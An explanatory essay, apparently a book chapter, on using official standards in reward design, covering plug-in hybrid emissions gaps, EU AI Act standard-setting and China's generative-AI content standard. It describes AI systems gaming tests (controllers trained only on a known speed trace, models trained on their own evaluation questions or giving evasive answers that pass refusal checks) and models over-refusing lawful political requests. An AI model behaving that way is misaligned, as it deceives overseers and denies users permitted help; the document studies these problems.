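A plug-in hybrid runs on its battery until the charge is low and then mainly on its engine. Its official figure depends on the utility factor, an assumption about how much of the distance its owner drives on electricity:

official CO2 = U × CO2 on battery + (1 − U) × CO2 on engine

Suppose a plug-in hybrid emits nothing on battery power and 150 g/km on its engine. If regulators assume that owners drive 80% of the distance on electricity, its official figure is 0.2 × 150 = 30 g/km. If an owner drives only 30% of the distance on electricity, the car emits an average of 105 g/km. If the owner never plugs it in, it emits 150 g/km, five times the official figure. The average plug-in hybrid registered in 2023 emitted about five times its official value.

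A laboratory can accurately measure a plug-in hybrid's emissions with the battery charged and with it depleted, and still produce a misleading result because the test assumes the wrong amount of charging by drivers. Carmakers did not have to tamper with the test, since selling more plug-in hybrids brought them closer to their CO2 targets whether or not buyers charged the cars.

Between 2018 and 2023, average official emissions from new cars fell by 28% and estimated real emissions by 15%, mostly because more people bought electric cars. Among cars with a combustion engine, official emissions fell by 16%, but real emissions fell by only about 1%.

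Regulators lowered the assumed electric share in 2025 and plan a further correction in 2027. But newmobility.news (2026) reports that a preliminary draft in the European Parliament would suspend future corrections. Officials decide whether to tighten a standard like this one, and manufacturers have an interest in that decision.

The repair has been slow even without such a suspension. The ICCT first reported the growing CO2 gap in 2012, and six years passed before every new car had to take the new test. The Commission has until the end of 2026 to assess a mechanism that, from 2030, would adjust each manufacturer's results if its gap grew. Díaz and colleagues think the mechanism could start in 2027 using the meter data. Either way, manufacturers will face no financial consequence for the gap itself until at least fifteen years after the first report. Once money depends on the meter readings,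 manufacturers will have a reason to influence those too.

### From engineers to learning systems

The 39% error in European fuel figures gives no basis for predicting the error in a reward function, such as a building controller's comfort score. Learning systems also don't usually negotiate their own limits, as the German government did on behalf of its carmakers, or respond to the threat of prison. Some engineers presumably refused to misuse a test because they thought it was wrong, but training has no such restraint unless the designer builds one in.

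Companies and optimising algorithms have the same incentive to work on the score when a test is fixed and the score is easier to improve than the thing it measures. Their opportunity to do so depends partly on the information available to them. A controller with a single temperature sensor is unlikely to recognise an inspection, but an engine controller receives speed, time and temperature, which is about all that Volkswagen's software needed to recognise one.

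Engineers have started to train engine controllers by reinforcement learning, though there seems to be no published study that puts a legal emissions limit into the reward. *Transfer of Reinforcement Learning-Based Controllers from Model- to Hardware-in-the-Loop* (2023) comes fairly close. Its agent controls the valve that feeds exhaust gas back into a diesel engine. Its reward includes

−f_NOx × m_NOx − f_soot × m_soot

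Here m is the mass of each pollutant that leaves the engine and f is that pollutant's weight in the reward function. Other terms penalise a lack of boost pressure, behaviour that could stall the engine, and failures. The researchers set the weights by repeated tuning.

*Production-Ready Automated ECU Calibration using Residual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that an agent with a similar task ended with less NOx but more soot than the existing calibration. Its total reward was −570.6, slightly better than the calibration's −574.9. The reward lets less NOx offset more soot, but the law sets a separate limit for each pollutant, so a car with too much soot fails however little NOx it emits. The law also applies at the tailpipe, after the catalysts and filters, while these rewards count what leaves the engine. A designer who wanted to use the legal limits would therefore need to measure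 emissions at the tailpipe and treat each limit as a hard constraint.

The choice of training trips would matter just as much. If a designer trained such an agent only on the official speed trace, it would never receive a penalty for NOx in any other kind of driving. It could learn settings that kept NOx low on the trace but not on a steep hill, even if nobody wrote code to detect the test. Under the English reading of the law, claimants would have to prove that the manufacturer intended this, and their best evidence might be the engineers' decision to train on that trace alone.

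## European standards for the AI Act: who writes them and when they arrive

Unlike Europe's emissions rules, the EU's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, sets no numerical targets for developers of high-risk AI systems. These systems include software that screens job applicants, scores credit or helps to control borders, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as lifts. Companies that provide them must manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs, allow human oversight and reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness.

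EU legislators left the details of the AI Act to harmonised standards, which private bodies write at the European Commission's request. A company that follows one can gain a presumption of conformity with the Act, a much stronger legal benefit than American courts usually give for following a standard.

### From a legal requirement to a cited standard

On 22 May 2023, the European Commission asked CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, and CENELEC, its counterpart for electrical technology, to write standards supporting the AI Act. Both are private associations of national standards bodies, and they had set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The request covers ten subjects: risk management, datasets, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

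*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) describes the steps that follow. Experts draft the text, using "shall" for a requirement and "should" for a recommendation. An annex matches the standard to the legal provisions it supports, and consultants appointed by the Commission check the match. National standards bodies then gather comments on the draft, in a stage called the enquiry, and vote on it. Finally, the Commission reviews the text and decides whether to cite it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. Until the Commission cites the standard, following it brings no presumption of conformity.

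Suppose two companies sell software that ranks job applicants. One followed a cited standard on data quality, and the other used its own method. If a regulator doubts the first company's data, the regulator has to show that the data fall short of the Act, whereas the second company has to show that its method was good enough. Standards are formally voluntary, but *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (Gornet and Maxwell, 2024) cites an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice who concluded that companies have no realistic alternative to following them.

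The presumption is narrower than it may sound.

| Question | Effect of following a cited standard |
|---|---|
| Does the system meet a requirement that the standard covers? | Authorities presume that it does and must prove otherwise |
| Does it meet the Act's other requirements? | None |
| Does it count as high-risk in the first place? | None |
| Must an outside body assess it? | For some systems, the company may do the assessment itself |
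| Was the product fit for its purpose under national sales law? | The court decides for itself |

The third row comes from draft guidelines that the Commission issued in May 2026. Under the draft, companies cannot leave the high-risk category by using harmonised standards and checking their own products, although Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* reports that some had hoped to.

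The last row comes from *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016), in which a builder sued a supplier over crushed stone that had damaged a building in Dublin. The Court of Justice held that the harmonised standard for such stone was part of EU law even though a private body had written it, because following it had legal effects. But the presumption did not bind an Irish court deciding under ordinary sales law whether the stone was fit for use. A rejected job applicant suing under discrimination law could probably argue, similarly, that following an AI Act standard did not settle the matter.

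A company that meets the requirements puts the CE mark on its product. Most providers of high-risk AI will assess their own systems, so the mark will usually mean that the company found its own product compliant. Gornet and Maxwell point out that faulty breast implants and glucose monitors have carried the mark.

### Who sits on the committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, searched LinkedIn and other public pages for *Bias baked in* and found 143 people who appeared to take part in the committee.

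| Interest | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| All others | 29 | 20% |

More than half of the corporate members worked for European companies and almost a quarter for American ones. Most European firms had one representative, but Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Huawei had four each.

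The count is incomplete, since the Commission put the number of experts at more than 200. It may also be skewed, because consultants have a commercial reason to advertise their committee work on LinkedIn and civil servants do not, although Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to suspect bias. The lists that some national bodies publish still support the general picture. Industry held more than half the seats on the French, British and Dutch AI committees, while civil society had 4% of the French seats and two of the 89 British ones.

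National committees matter more than the headcount at JTC 21 because national delegations vote on drafts. A multinational can join the national body in every country where it has a branch. One anonymous expert described a meeting where people from seven countries supported similar views and later turned out to have the same line manager. A former employee of the European consumer organisation BEUC recalled experts from different countries defending the same company's comments.

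The EU funds four organisations to represent consumers, workers, small firms and the environment in standard-setting, but they have no vote. Smaller participants also struggle with the workload. One person from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months just to get access to the documents. Gornet (2025), in *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, interviewed JTC 21 experts and found that those from large companies tended to work in teams, while academics and civil society experts struggled to find the time and money to take part.

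These are serious defects by Habermas's test of fair bargaining. Pilots could partly represent passengers when RTCA accepted ACAS X. Job applicants and asylum seekers have nobody comparable on JTC 21, although trade unions and consumer groups can represent some of their interests.

### An argument about the meaning of risk

Much of the drafting started from existing international standards. More than a third of the standards in progress at JTC 21 had a high or very high degree of similarity to texts from ISO and its electrotechnical counterpart, the IEC. The European standards organisations normally give priority to international standards. Industry dominates the international bodies even more than the European ones, and the groups representing workers and consumers in Europe have no automatic right to attend international meetings.

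American technology companies wanted JTC 21 to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, as the basis for the Act's quality-management rules. The Commission objected that ISO defines risk as risk to the organisation, whereas the Act covers risk to health, safety and fundamental rights. An expert who worked on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that ISO's definition would have let companies balance profit against human rights.

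If "risk" covers both lost profit and harm to applicants, the two belong in the same sum, like speed and headway in the freeway controller's reward. The Act's definition excludes profit from that sum. The committee eventually agreed to go through the international text line by line and depart from it where European law required. As a result, work on the quality-management standard started more than a year late.

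The process probably worked in this case. Well-funded companies wanted a text that did not fit the law, and the experts and officials who objected got a different one. But the public could not follow the argument at the time, and most of what is known about it comes from anonymous sources.

### Oversight and the Ombudsman's inquiry

Defenders answer that companies have the technical knowledge a standard needs. The Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry's majority was "a functional feature" of highly technical standards, and that far more civil society experts were taking part than for other safety rules. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that about 200 people from 22 European countries registered for JTC 21's November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen. Consumer groups, trade unions, small firms and several non-profits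 had representatives there.

People outside the committees can also comment on drafts through their national standards body. CEN (2025) reports that all its members make draft national standards available to anyone who asks, and that 91% have an online platform for comments. These figures cover national standards in every field and don't measure how many people commented on AI standards.

Commission officials attend JTC 21's meetings as observers and advisers but do not draft the standards. The Commission still has the final say, because it can refuse to cite a standard and can write its own "common specifications" if the standards deal inadequately with fundamental rights. Hennessy and Mügge, in *European standardization in flux*, find that it has intervened in AI standards to an exceptional degree, joining working-group discussions, especially those on fundamental rights. They warn that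 such intervention could damage the integrity of European standard-setting more broadly.

When officials intervene, the public gains some indirect control, because the European Parliament can dismiss the Commission. But this control is weak over any particular standard. Gornet and Maxwell note that neither Parliament nor the member states can veto a standard, and that the Commission lacks the staff to examine each one thoroughly.

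The Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that it was not responsible for what the standards organisations produced or how they produced it. The group complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions. She opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. She wrote in *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that the Commission's position seemed difficult to reconcile with recent case law. In *James Elliott*, the Court had said that the Commission must monitor the standards organisations' work in detail.

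The Commission's answer matters for the claim of democratic authority. If the Commission's supervision connects a private committee to the voters, it cannot also disclaim responsibility for the committee's work.

Anjinho also asked why the public could not see JTC 21's membership list or meeting minutes. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) had called transparency a key principle of standard-setting and referred to a code of conduct that binds every participant. The same code forbids participants to reveal who else attends. The Commission cited data protection and copyright as reasons to withhold the minutes.

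On 27 November 2026, European Ombudsman Anjinho called on the Commission to make the development of EU standards for AI more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Ombudsman cannot force an institution to act, and the first standard already had legal effect by then.

### Paying to read the law

Standards bodies usually sell their texts. Two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for free access to four harmonised standards. The Commission refused to protect commercial interests, and a lower EU court upheld the refusal. On 5 March 2024, the Court of Justice overturned that ruling. It found an overriding public interest in disclosure, partly because people may need a standard to check whether a product complies with the law.

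The presumption of conformity makes access to the standards especially important. When a company has followed a cited standard, anyone who believes its system still breaks the Act has to explain why. A rejected applicant's lawyer can hardly do that without reading the standard. An employer can buy a copy as a business expense, but the cost may deter an applicant, a journalist or a small charity.

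Gornet and Maxwell say that the judgment left copyright in place and left it unclear whether the Commission must publish harmonised standards or only release them on request. More than a year later, *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) still found that restricted access led researchers to use definitions of robustness other than the official one. An auditor and a designer could then test the same system for different things while both believed they were testing its robustness.

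The ruling also concerned finished standards. The European Ombudsman noted during the inquiry that the Court did not decide whether the public has a right to agendas, minutes or lists of participants. An auditor may therefore be able to check a system against a clause but not to find out why the committee wrote it or who asked for it.

### Late standards and a postponed law

The AI Act is the clearest example of standards lagging behind the law. Legislators set a date for companies' duties to take effect, but the standards companies needed to meet those duties were not ready.

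| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2021 | CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 |
| 22 May 2023 | The Commission requests the standards |
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| During 2025 | The Commission wants the standards finished |
| 2 August 2026 | Original start of the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 19 October 2026 | The Commission announces the first citation in the Official Journal |
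| 2 December 2027 | New start for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | New start for high-risk AI in regulated products |

By autumn 2025, the work was so late that the board overseeing CEN and CENELEC's standards programme stepped in. ETUC reports that the board made two decisions to help JTC 21 deliver the standards. At that time, the Commission expected the first standards in 2026.

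The first citation came three years and five months after the request. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, from the Spanish engineering portal Ingenieros.es, identifies the standard as EN 18286:2026, which covers quality management for providers of high-risk systems. Under the original timetable, the duties would by then have applied to companies for eleven weeks.

By then, the EU had amended the Act to postpone its deadlines by sixteen months for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and by twelve months for AI in products such as lifts and medical devices. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* says missing standards and guidance had made the August 2026 deadline unrealistic for many businesses. The European Parliament's *AI Act* says the law is expected to take full effect in 2028, seven years after the Commission proposed it.

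The Act's high-risk duties did not legally depend on the standards. Companies could have proved compliance in other ways, though at greater cost and risk. Even so, a delay in private committees helped postpone protections that elected legislators had already voted for. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's sources suspected large companies of slowing the work deliberately, but offered no proof. The argument over ISO/IEC 42001 suggests a less sinister reason for part of the delay, since adopting the international text unchanged would have been quicker but would have produced a worse standard.

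A committee that gave trade unions and disability groups time to study each draft would have a better claim to speak for the people affected, but those people would probably wait even longer for protection. The Commission could shorten the wait by writing common specifications itself, although it would then need the technical expertise it now gets from industry.

### What a designer could take from the texts

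A designer would find few limits to copy from these standards. Gornet concludes that standards bodies have avoided hard value choices by keeping their texts general. She expects the main text, a framework for trustworthy AI, to largely repeat existing legal and ethical principles. Sebastian Hallensleben, the committee's chair at the time, told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards tend to concern processes more than outcomes, which makes outcomes harder to enforce. EN 18286 is an example, because it concerns how a company organises its work.

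There is also a technical reason for this. JTC 21 writes mainly horizontal standards, which apply to AI in every industry. Bisconti and Galisai argue that such standards cannot contain meaningful pass marks, because a miss rate acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. The table applies their account of what horizontal standards can require to software that ranks job applicants.

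| Subject | What a general standard can require | What the designer still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Link every hazard to a control | How much risk may remain |
| Data | Record where data came from and analyse bias | Which measure of bias to use, and how much to accept |
| Logging | Record inputs, outputs and the model version | Very little |
| Human oversight | Let staff inspect and override a ranking | When the system should refer a case to them |
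| Robustness | Run a described family of tests | Which changes to test and how large a drop to allow |

Logging and the ability to override are the easiest to use, because the system either has them or does not. A designer could make them hard constraints by blocking any ranking that the system fails to log. They would shape how the system operates but would not specify which applicants it should prefer.

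Robustness is much harder. Tamponi and colleagues define it as stable performance when the input changes, and point out that this means little until someone specifies which performance and which changes. When they wrote, the only international robustness standard the EU had adopted was a general overview of ways to assess neural networks.

An invented reward for the hiring software shows what is missing:

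r = A − w × max[A − Aₚ − δ, 0]

Here A is the share of ordinary CVs that the software judges correctly, Aₚ is the share it judges correctly after some change to the CVs, δ is the drop in accuracy the designer tolerates, and w is the weight on any drop beyond δ. Suppose the software is right on 90% of ordinary CVs, 87% of CVs with spelling mistakes and 78% of CVs that applicants translated from another language. The designer tolerates a drop of five percentage points and sets w at 2.

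The designer could truthfully report having tested robustness with either spelling mistakes or translated CVs, but the choice changes the reward. With spelling mistakes, the drop is three points, there is no penalty, and the score is 0.90. With translated CVs, the drop is twelve points, seven more than allowed, and the score falls to 0.90 − 2 × 0.07 = 0.76. Training would then push the software to treat translated CVs better. If the designer used only the spelling test, the reward would not push the software to do so, and immigrants would bear most of the errors.

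Even choosing A involves a judgment. Tamponi and colleagues compare a video filter for children, which should block some harmless videos to avoid showing a harmful one, with a shoplifting detector, where an operator may accept false alarms to catch most thieves. A single accuracy figure does not show this difference.

Gornet, Tamponi and colleagues, and Bisconti and Galisai suggest adding more specific standards for particular uses. A standard for clinical software, for example, could state how many sick patients the system must detect. This would give designers real limits, and doctors and patients would know which committee to contact. But it would also require many more standards, and the current system took over three years to produce its first. Tamponi and colleagues would also add a shared collection of tests that companies and researchers could update more quickly.

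General standards could still help designers find faults in a reward function. Bisconti and Galisai want the standards to require a team independent of the developers to test for known kinds of failure, including reward hacking. Such a test might reveal that the software had learned to favour, say, long CVs, though it would not supply the right reward.

### Whether a committee can set limits on discrimination

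Before the AI Act, harmonised standards mostly covered safety, health and the environment. A committee could specify, for example, how much heat a material must withstand, and a laboratory could test it. The Act is the first EU law to use harmonised standards for fundamental rights, and Gornet and Maxwell think standards cannot be used to certify compliance with those rights. Whether a right has been violated depends on the circumstances, and they think that is for a judge to decide.

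They object especially to thresholds. A limit on unfairness would in effect set how much discrimination the law accepts, and a company that met it could claim to be "fair enough" and stop trying to improve. The four-fifths rule supports their worry, since it was meant to flag cases for investigators and developers made it a target for their models.

Choosing the measure can be as contentious as choosing the limit. Gornet and Maxwell discuss measures for facial recognition from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, some of which compare the best and worst results across groups while others average them. Suppose one system makes errors on 1% of people in each of three groups and 9% in a fourth, while another makes errors on 3% in every group. If the groups are the same size, both systems average 3%, so a standard based on the average would rate them equally, even though the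 first system's error rate is nine times as high for the fourth group as for the others. Comparing the best and worst groups would reveal this gap, but Gornet and Maxwell warn that small changes in the test can greatly alter the results of such comparisons.

They would therefore let standards define the available measures and how to calculate them, and leave regulators and judges to decide which measure applies and what result is good enough. Auditors could then compare systems on the same scale. Natalia Giorgi, who represents ETUC in standard-setting, also sees room for useful rules on practical matters, such as who receives a report when a system appears to discriminate, but she does not think private organisations should decide questions of rights.

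Bisconti and Galisai defend standards on practical grounds. Without them, every company would invent its own proof of compliance, and assessors could not easily compare the proofs. This is a good argument for common tests and records, but it doesn't show that a committee should decide how many wrongly rejected applicants are acceptable. The specific standards Bisconti and Galisai propose would often raise that question, because an error rate for a hiring or policing tool also describes how the tool treats people.

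Leaving the threshold out also has a drawback, because a designer needs a number before training begins, whereas a judge can wait for a complaint and examine what happened. If neither the law nor the standard contains a number, the company chooses it, usually assesses the result itself, and may still gain the presumption of conformity for having followed the prescribed process. The company's limit then has the authority of an official standard even though no official has seen it. A committee can put numbers into an AI standard, as China's did when it set pass marks for generative AI.

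## China's content standard for generative AI

On 29 February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, released *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), numbered TC260-003. It covers chatbots, image generators and similar services open to the public in mainland China. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China later issued a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. Unlike the European texts, both documents set pass marks for what a model generates.

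### Thirty-one risks and three sets of questions

The two texts list the same 31 risks in five groups.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating core socialist values | 8 | Inciting subversion, harming the national image, promoting terrorism or obscenity | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets | 20 |
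| Violating other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invading privacy, harming health | 20 |
| Failing the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or finance | 20 |

A company writes at least 2,000 questions that cover all 31 risks and tests its model on at least 1,000 of them, drawn at random. At least 90% of the model's answers must contain none of the risks.

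Two more sets, of at least 500 questions each, test when the model refuses. One contains questions it should refuse. The company samples at least 300 of these, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the sample. The other contains questions it should answer, including some on China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of a sample.

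The national standard requires a 90% pass rate in its main text but lists the refusal rates and question-set sizes in an appendix "for reference". The main text does require a model to refuse obviously extreme questions and answer all others.

### How the numbers affect permission to operate

The national standard is formally "recommended", according to the vendor's listing *GB/T 45654-2025* (2025). Its practical force comes from a licensing system, which Pan and Xu describe in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. Under 2023 government rules, a company whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before launch. The CAC can fine companies or shut them down. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had completed the process, according to *Chinese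 LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* by CEIAS, a Central European think tank on Asia.

For this filing, a company assesses itself against TC260-003's tests or hires an outside assessor, then submits a report. The managers responsible for the company, for safety and for legal matters sign any self-assessment. A company can report that it fails some requirements if it explains why and says how it plans to meet them, so the pass marks are not quite absolute.

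### Turning the pass marks into a reward

A designer could use these numbers almost as they stand. They are official, a program can calculate them, and meeting them helps a company get permission to operate. An invented reward might be

r = H − w × (max[0.90 − Q, 0] + max[0.95 − R, 0] + max[N − 0.05, 0])

Here H is how helpful the answers are, Q is the share of answers free of the 31 risks, R is the refusal rate on questions the model should refuse, N is the refusal rate on questions it should answer, and w is the weight on missing a pass mark.

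Unlike the comfort standards and traffic laws, this standard sets a limit on violations and implies rough weights for different risks. The 90% rate sets the limit, which a designer working from a statute usually has to invent. The weights come from the question set, because a risk with 50 questions affects Q more than a risk with 20. But the minimums add up to only 1,130 questions, and the company decides which risks the other 870 cover. If none of those 870 concerned discrimination, a model could fail all 200 questions on four kinds of discrimination and still reach 90%.

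The reward function also penalizes gaming the test by refusing everything. A model that did this would produce no risky content, so Q and R would both be 1, but N would also be 1 and the reward would fall by 0.95w.

A model can pass all three tests more easily by answering a question about Chinese history with a vague paragraph that repeats the official position. The answer isn't a refusal and contains none of the listed risks. Only H could count against it, and H depends on who judges helpfulness.

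The national standard also suggests that companies use a bank of risky questions to optimise the model and then test it again. The clause doesn't call for new questions in the second test, so a company could train its model on the same questions later used to score it, much as carmakers prepared for a published speed trace. The appendix does advise updating the questions at least once a month.

### Has anyone trained a model this way?

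No chatbot developer is known to have published an account of training against the standard's pass marks. Both texts include reinforcement learning among the methods companies should use to fix safety problems, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu helped draft the national standard. It is reasonable to infer that some companies use the tests in training, but nobody outside them can tell whether the pass marks are part of a reward, or how much weight they have.

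The closest documented case is a content filter. In *CHILLGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 405,007 examples to train a program to sort Chinese text into five groups and 31 risks. These categories match the standard's, although Yu and colleagues credit them to two internet regulations and China's Civil Code. Several Chinese language models voted on whether each example was safe, so the filter learned how those models interpret the categories. A developer could adapt such a filter to score a chatbot's answers during training, but Yu and colleagues do not report doing so.

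The CAC has reported changes that companies made under pressure during a 2025 campaign. According to Pan and Xu, one company stopped using questionable data sources, and others improved their software for blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content. These are changes to data and filters, and the CAC did not mention rewards in its report.

### What Chinese models refuse

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in most cases 100 times each. Many of the questions were about protests, dissidents and other subjects that the government is known to censor. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused to answer between 10% (ChatGLM) and 60% (BaiChuan) of the time. DeepSeek refused about 36% of the time. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of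 the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so weaker technology alone can't explain it. But American and Chinese models differ in many ways, and Pan and Xu caution that their study doesn't establish that regulation caused the refusals.

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a design that better isolates the subject of a request. They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the place names and the word for the government.

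| Models | Refused when set in China | Refused when set in a foreign democracy | Refused when set in a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi, a Chinese model, gave detailed help with a petition in a Canadian city but refused to help with the same petition in Chinese cities. The Chinese models were more likely to refuse requests to organise people than requests to express an opinion, even when the organisers supported the government (53.7% compared with 23.6%). They refused 42% of requests that criticised the government without organising anyone.

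That last figure seems hard to reconcile with a standard that requires models to answer everything except obviously extreme questions. Three of the four models could correctly classify such criticism as unconnected with mobilisation about 95% of the time, so the refusals were not simply classification errors. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers may make their models refuse too much because letting something forbidden through has worse consequences for them. The 5% limit on refusals does little to prevent this if the company leaves such requests out of its own question set.

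Counting refusals can also miss answers that avoid the request or steer the reader. In Chinese, the same models refused outright less often when the request concerned China, but 23% of their political answers avoided helping in some other way, such as pointing the user to official channels, compared with only 2% in English. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) reports that refusals in one family of models fell to zero over three generations while the answers increasingly steered readers towards a particular account, so an auditor who checked only the refusal rate would have recorded an improvement.

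### Data, filters or deliberate tuning

Training data explains part of the pattern. *State media control influences large language models* (2026) found that commercial models gave more positive answers about China's leaders and institutions when people asked in Chinese than in English. Osmonbekov's *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (2026) lists GPT-4o and Claude Opus among those models. American companies built both, so state media can influence a model whose developer never filed with the CAC.

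Missing data is a less convincing explanation for the refusals. Frank found the internal signal that nine openly available models used to recognise politically sensitive subjects. Removing it made most of the models he tested give accurate answers, so they already had the facts. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compared the Chinese model Qwen before and after its final training. The two versions differed sharply on China-sensitive prompts, while a similar comparison of an American model showed no such difference. This suggests that the refusals come from the final training, though not necessarily from a deliberate choice.

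Filters outside the model also cause some refusals. Liu and colleagues counted a platform's blocking messages as refusals, so their figures don't separate refusals a model learned from those a filter caused.

None of this isolates the effect of the standard. In 2023, before TC260 released its document, Pan and Xu tested three of their four Chinese models, including BaiChuan, which refused most often. Political restrictions therefore came before the pass marks. To learn what the pass marks added, researchers would need training records, or at least versions of one company's model from before and after February 2024.

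### Whom the standard protects

The Chinese authorities present the standard as a safety measure, writing in its introduction that generative AI has brought convenience but also many new risks, which make "safety baselines" urgent. Several provisions would be welcome in most countries. Companies need people's consent to train on their personal information, and users must be able to stop a service from training on their input in no more than four clicks. Companies must also let guardians limit children's use and give the public a way to complain.

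The authorities also consulted the public. Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* reports that TC260 published a draft for review in October 2023, and AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* contains a draft of the national standard that went out for feedback. Of the 41 drafting organisations named in the final text, 23 are companies and the rest are universities, research institutes and state bodies, including an institute of the Ministry of Public Security. None is a trade union, consumer group or journalists' association.

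Critics see a different purpose in the first group of risks. They think a ban on "harming the national image" protects the government from the public. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which translated TC260's document, notes that some of the risks are widely recognised abroad but others are specific to China's "tightly censored" internet. Pan and Xu regard the rules behind the standard as an extension of the state's censorship system, in which private companies do the censoring.

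### Official, auditable and democratic

People who argue for official standards tend to assume that these three properties come together. China's standard is official, and outsiders can check more of it than they can of the European standard, because anyone can download the Chinese text and read the names of the people who drafted it.

| Rule | Official | Auditable | Democratic |
|---|---|---|---|
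| China's content standard | Yes | Partly: public pass marks, but each company's own questions | No |
| European AI quality-management standard | Yes | Partly: records of process, no pass marks for outputs | Weakly, through the Commission |
| UK draft principles for automated vehicles | Yes | Partly: no numerical targets | Yes: Parliament required them and has to approve them |
| MovieLens ranking formula | No | Yes: published weights | No |

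The pass marks are of limited use to an auditor because two companies that each report 90% may have asked questions of very different difficulty, and TC260-003 doesn't require either to publish its questions. Researchers such as Pan and Xu learned more by questioning the models directly.

Chinese citizens can't vote out the government that issued the standard, so public comment doesn't make it democratic. People normally contest a bad rule by criticising it and organising against it, and Chinese models often refuse to help with either. By Habermas's test, the people affected had no equal chance to exert pressure when the standard was made, and a model that follows it may leave them less chance to do so afterwards.

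### Two replies from defenders

A defender of official standards could accept only those from democratic bodies, as Kolt and colleagues do. This easily excludes TC260, but the designer then has to judge whether every other source is democratic. A strict test would also exclude the RTCA committee that accepted ACAS X, because nobody elected it, and ISO, which publishes the comfort standard, because China's national standards body is a member.

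Rejecting the whole standard would also discard useful rules along with the censorship. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), a set of safety tests based on government rules, found that Chinese regulations cover risks that the American rules it examined left out, such as celebrating suffering and certain kinds of defamation. A designer could still adopt such a rule because it prevents harm, but then its results would justify it rather than its official origin. A company that rejected the whole standard would probably have to stay out of China, leaving people there with only the services of developers who follow it.

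The other reply is to defer to each territory's law, as a car might switch traffic rules at a border. A company can then operate in China and defend its conduct before Chinese regulators. But it must help withhold political information from the people the rule governs, and it can no longer claim that following official standards gives its system democratic authority. If it makes an exception for rules that violate human rights, it may lose its permission to operate there.

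When developers defer to an official standard by building it into a reward function, its effects are also hard to confine to one territory, because training changes the model itself. A company can switch off a filter for users abroad, but Liu and colleagues point out that restrictions in a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are in every copy. TC260-003 applies to services for the public in mainland China. However, a developer in Toronto who builds an app on a downloaded Chinese model could pass its restrictions on to Canadian users, who may not know the standard exists.
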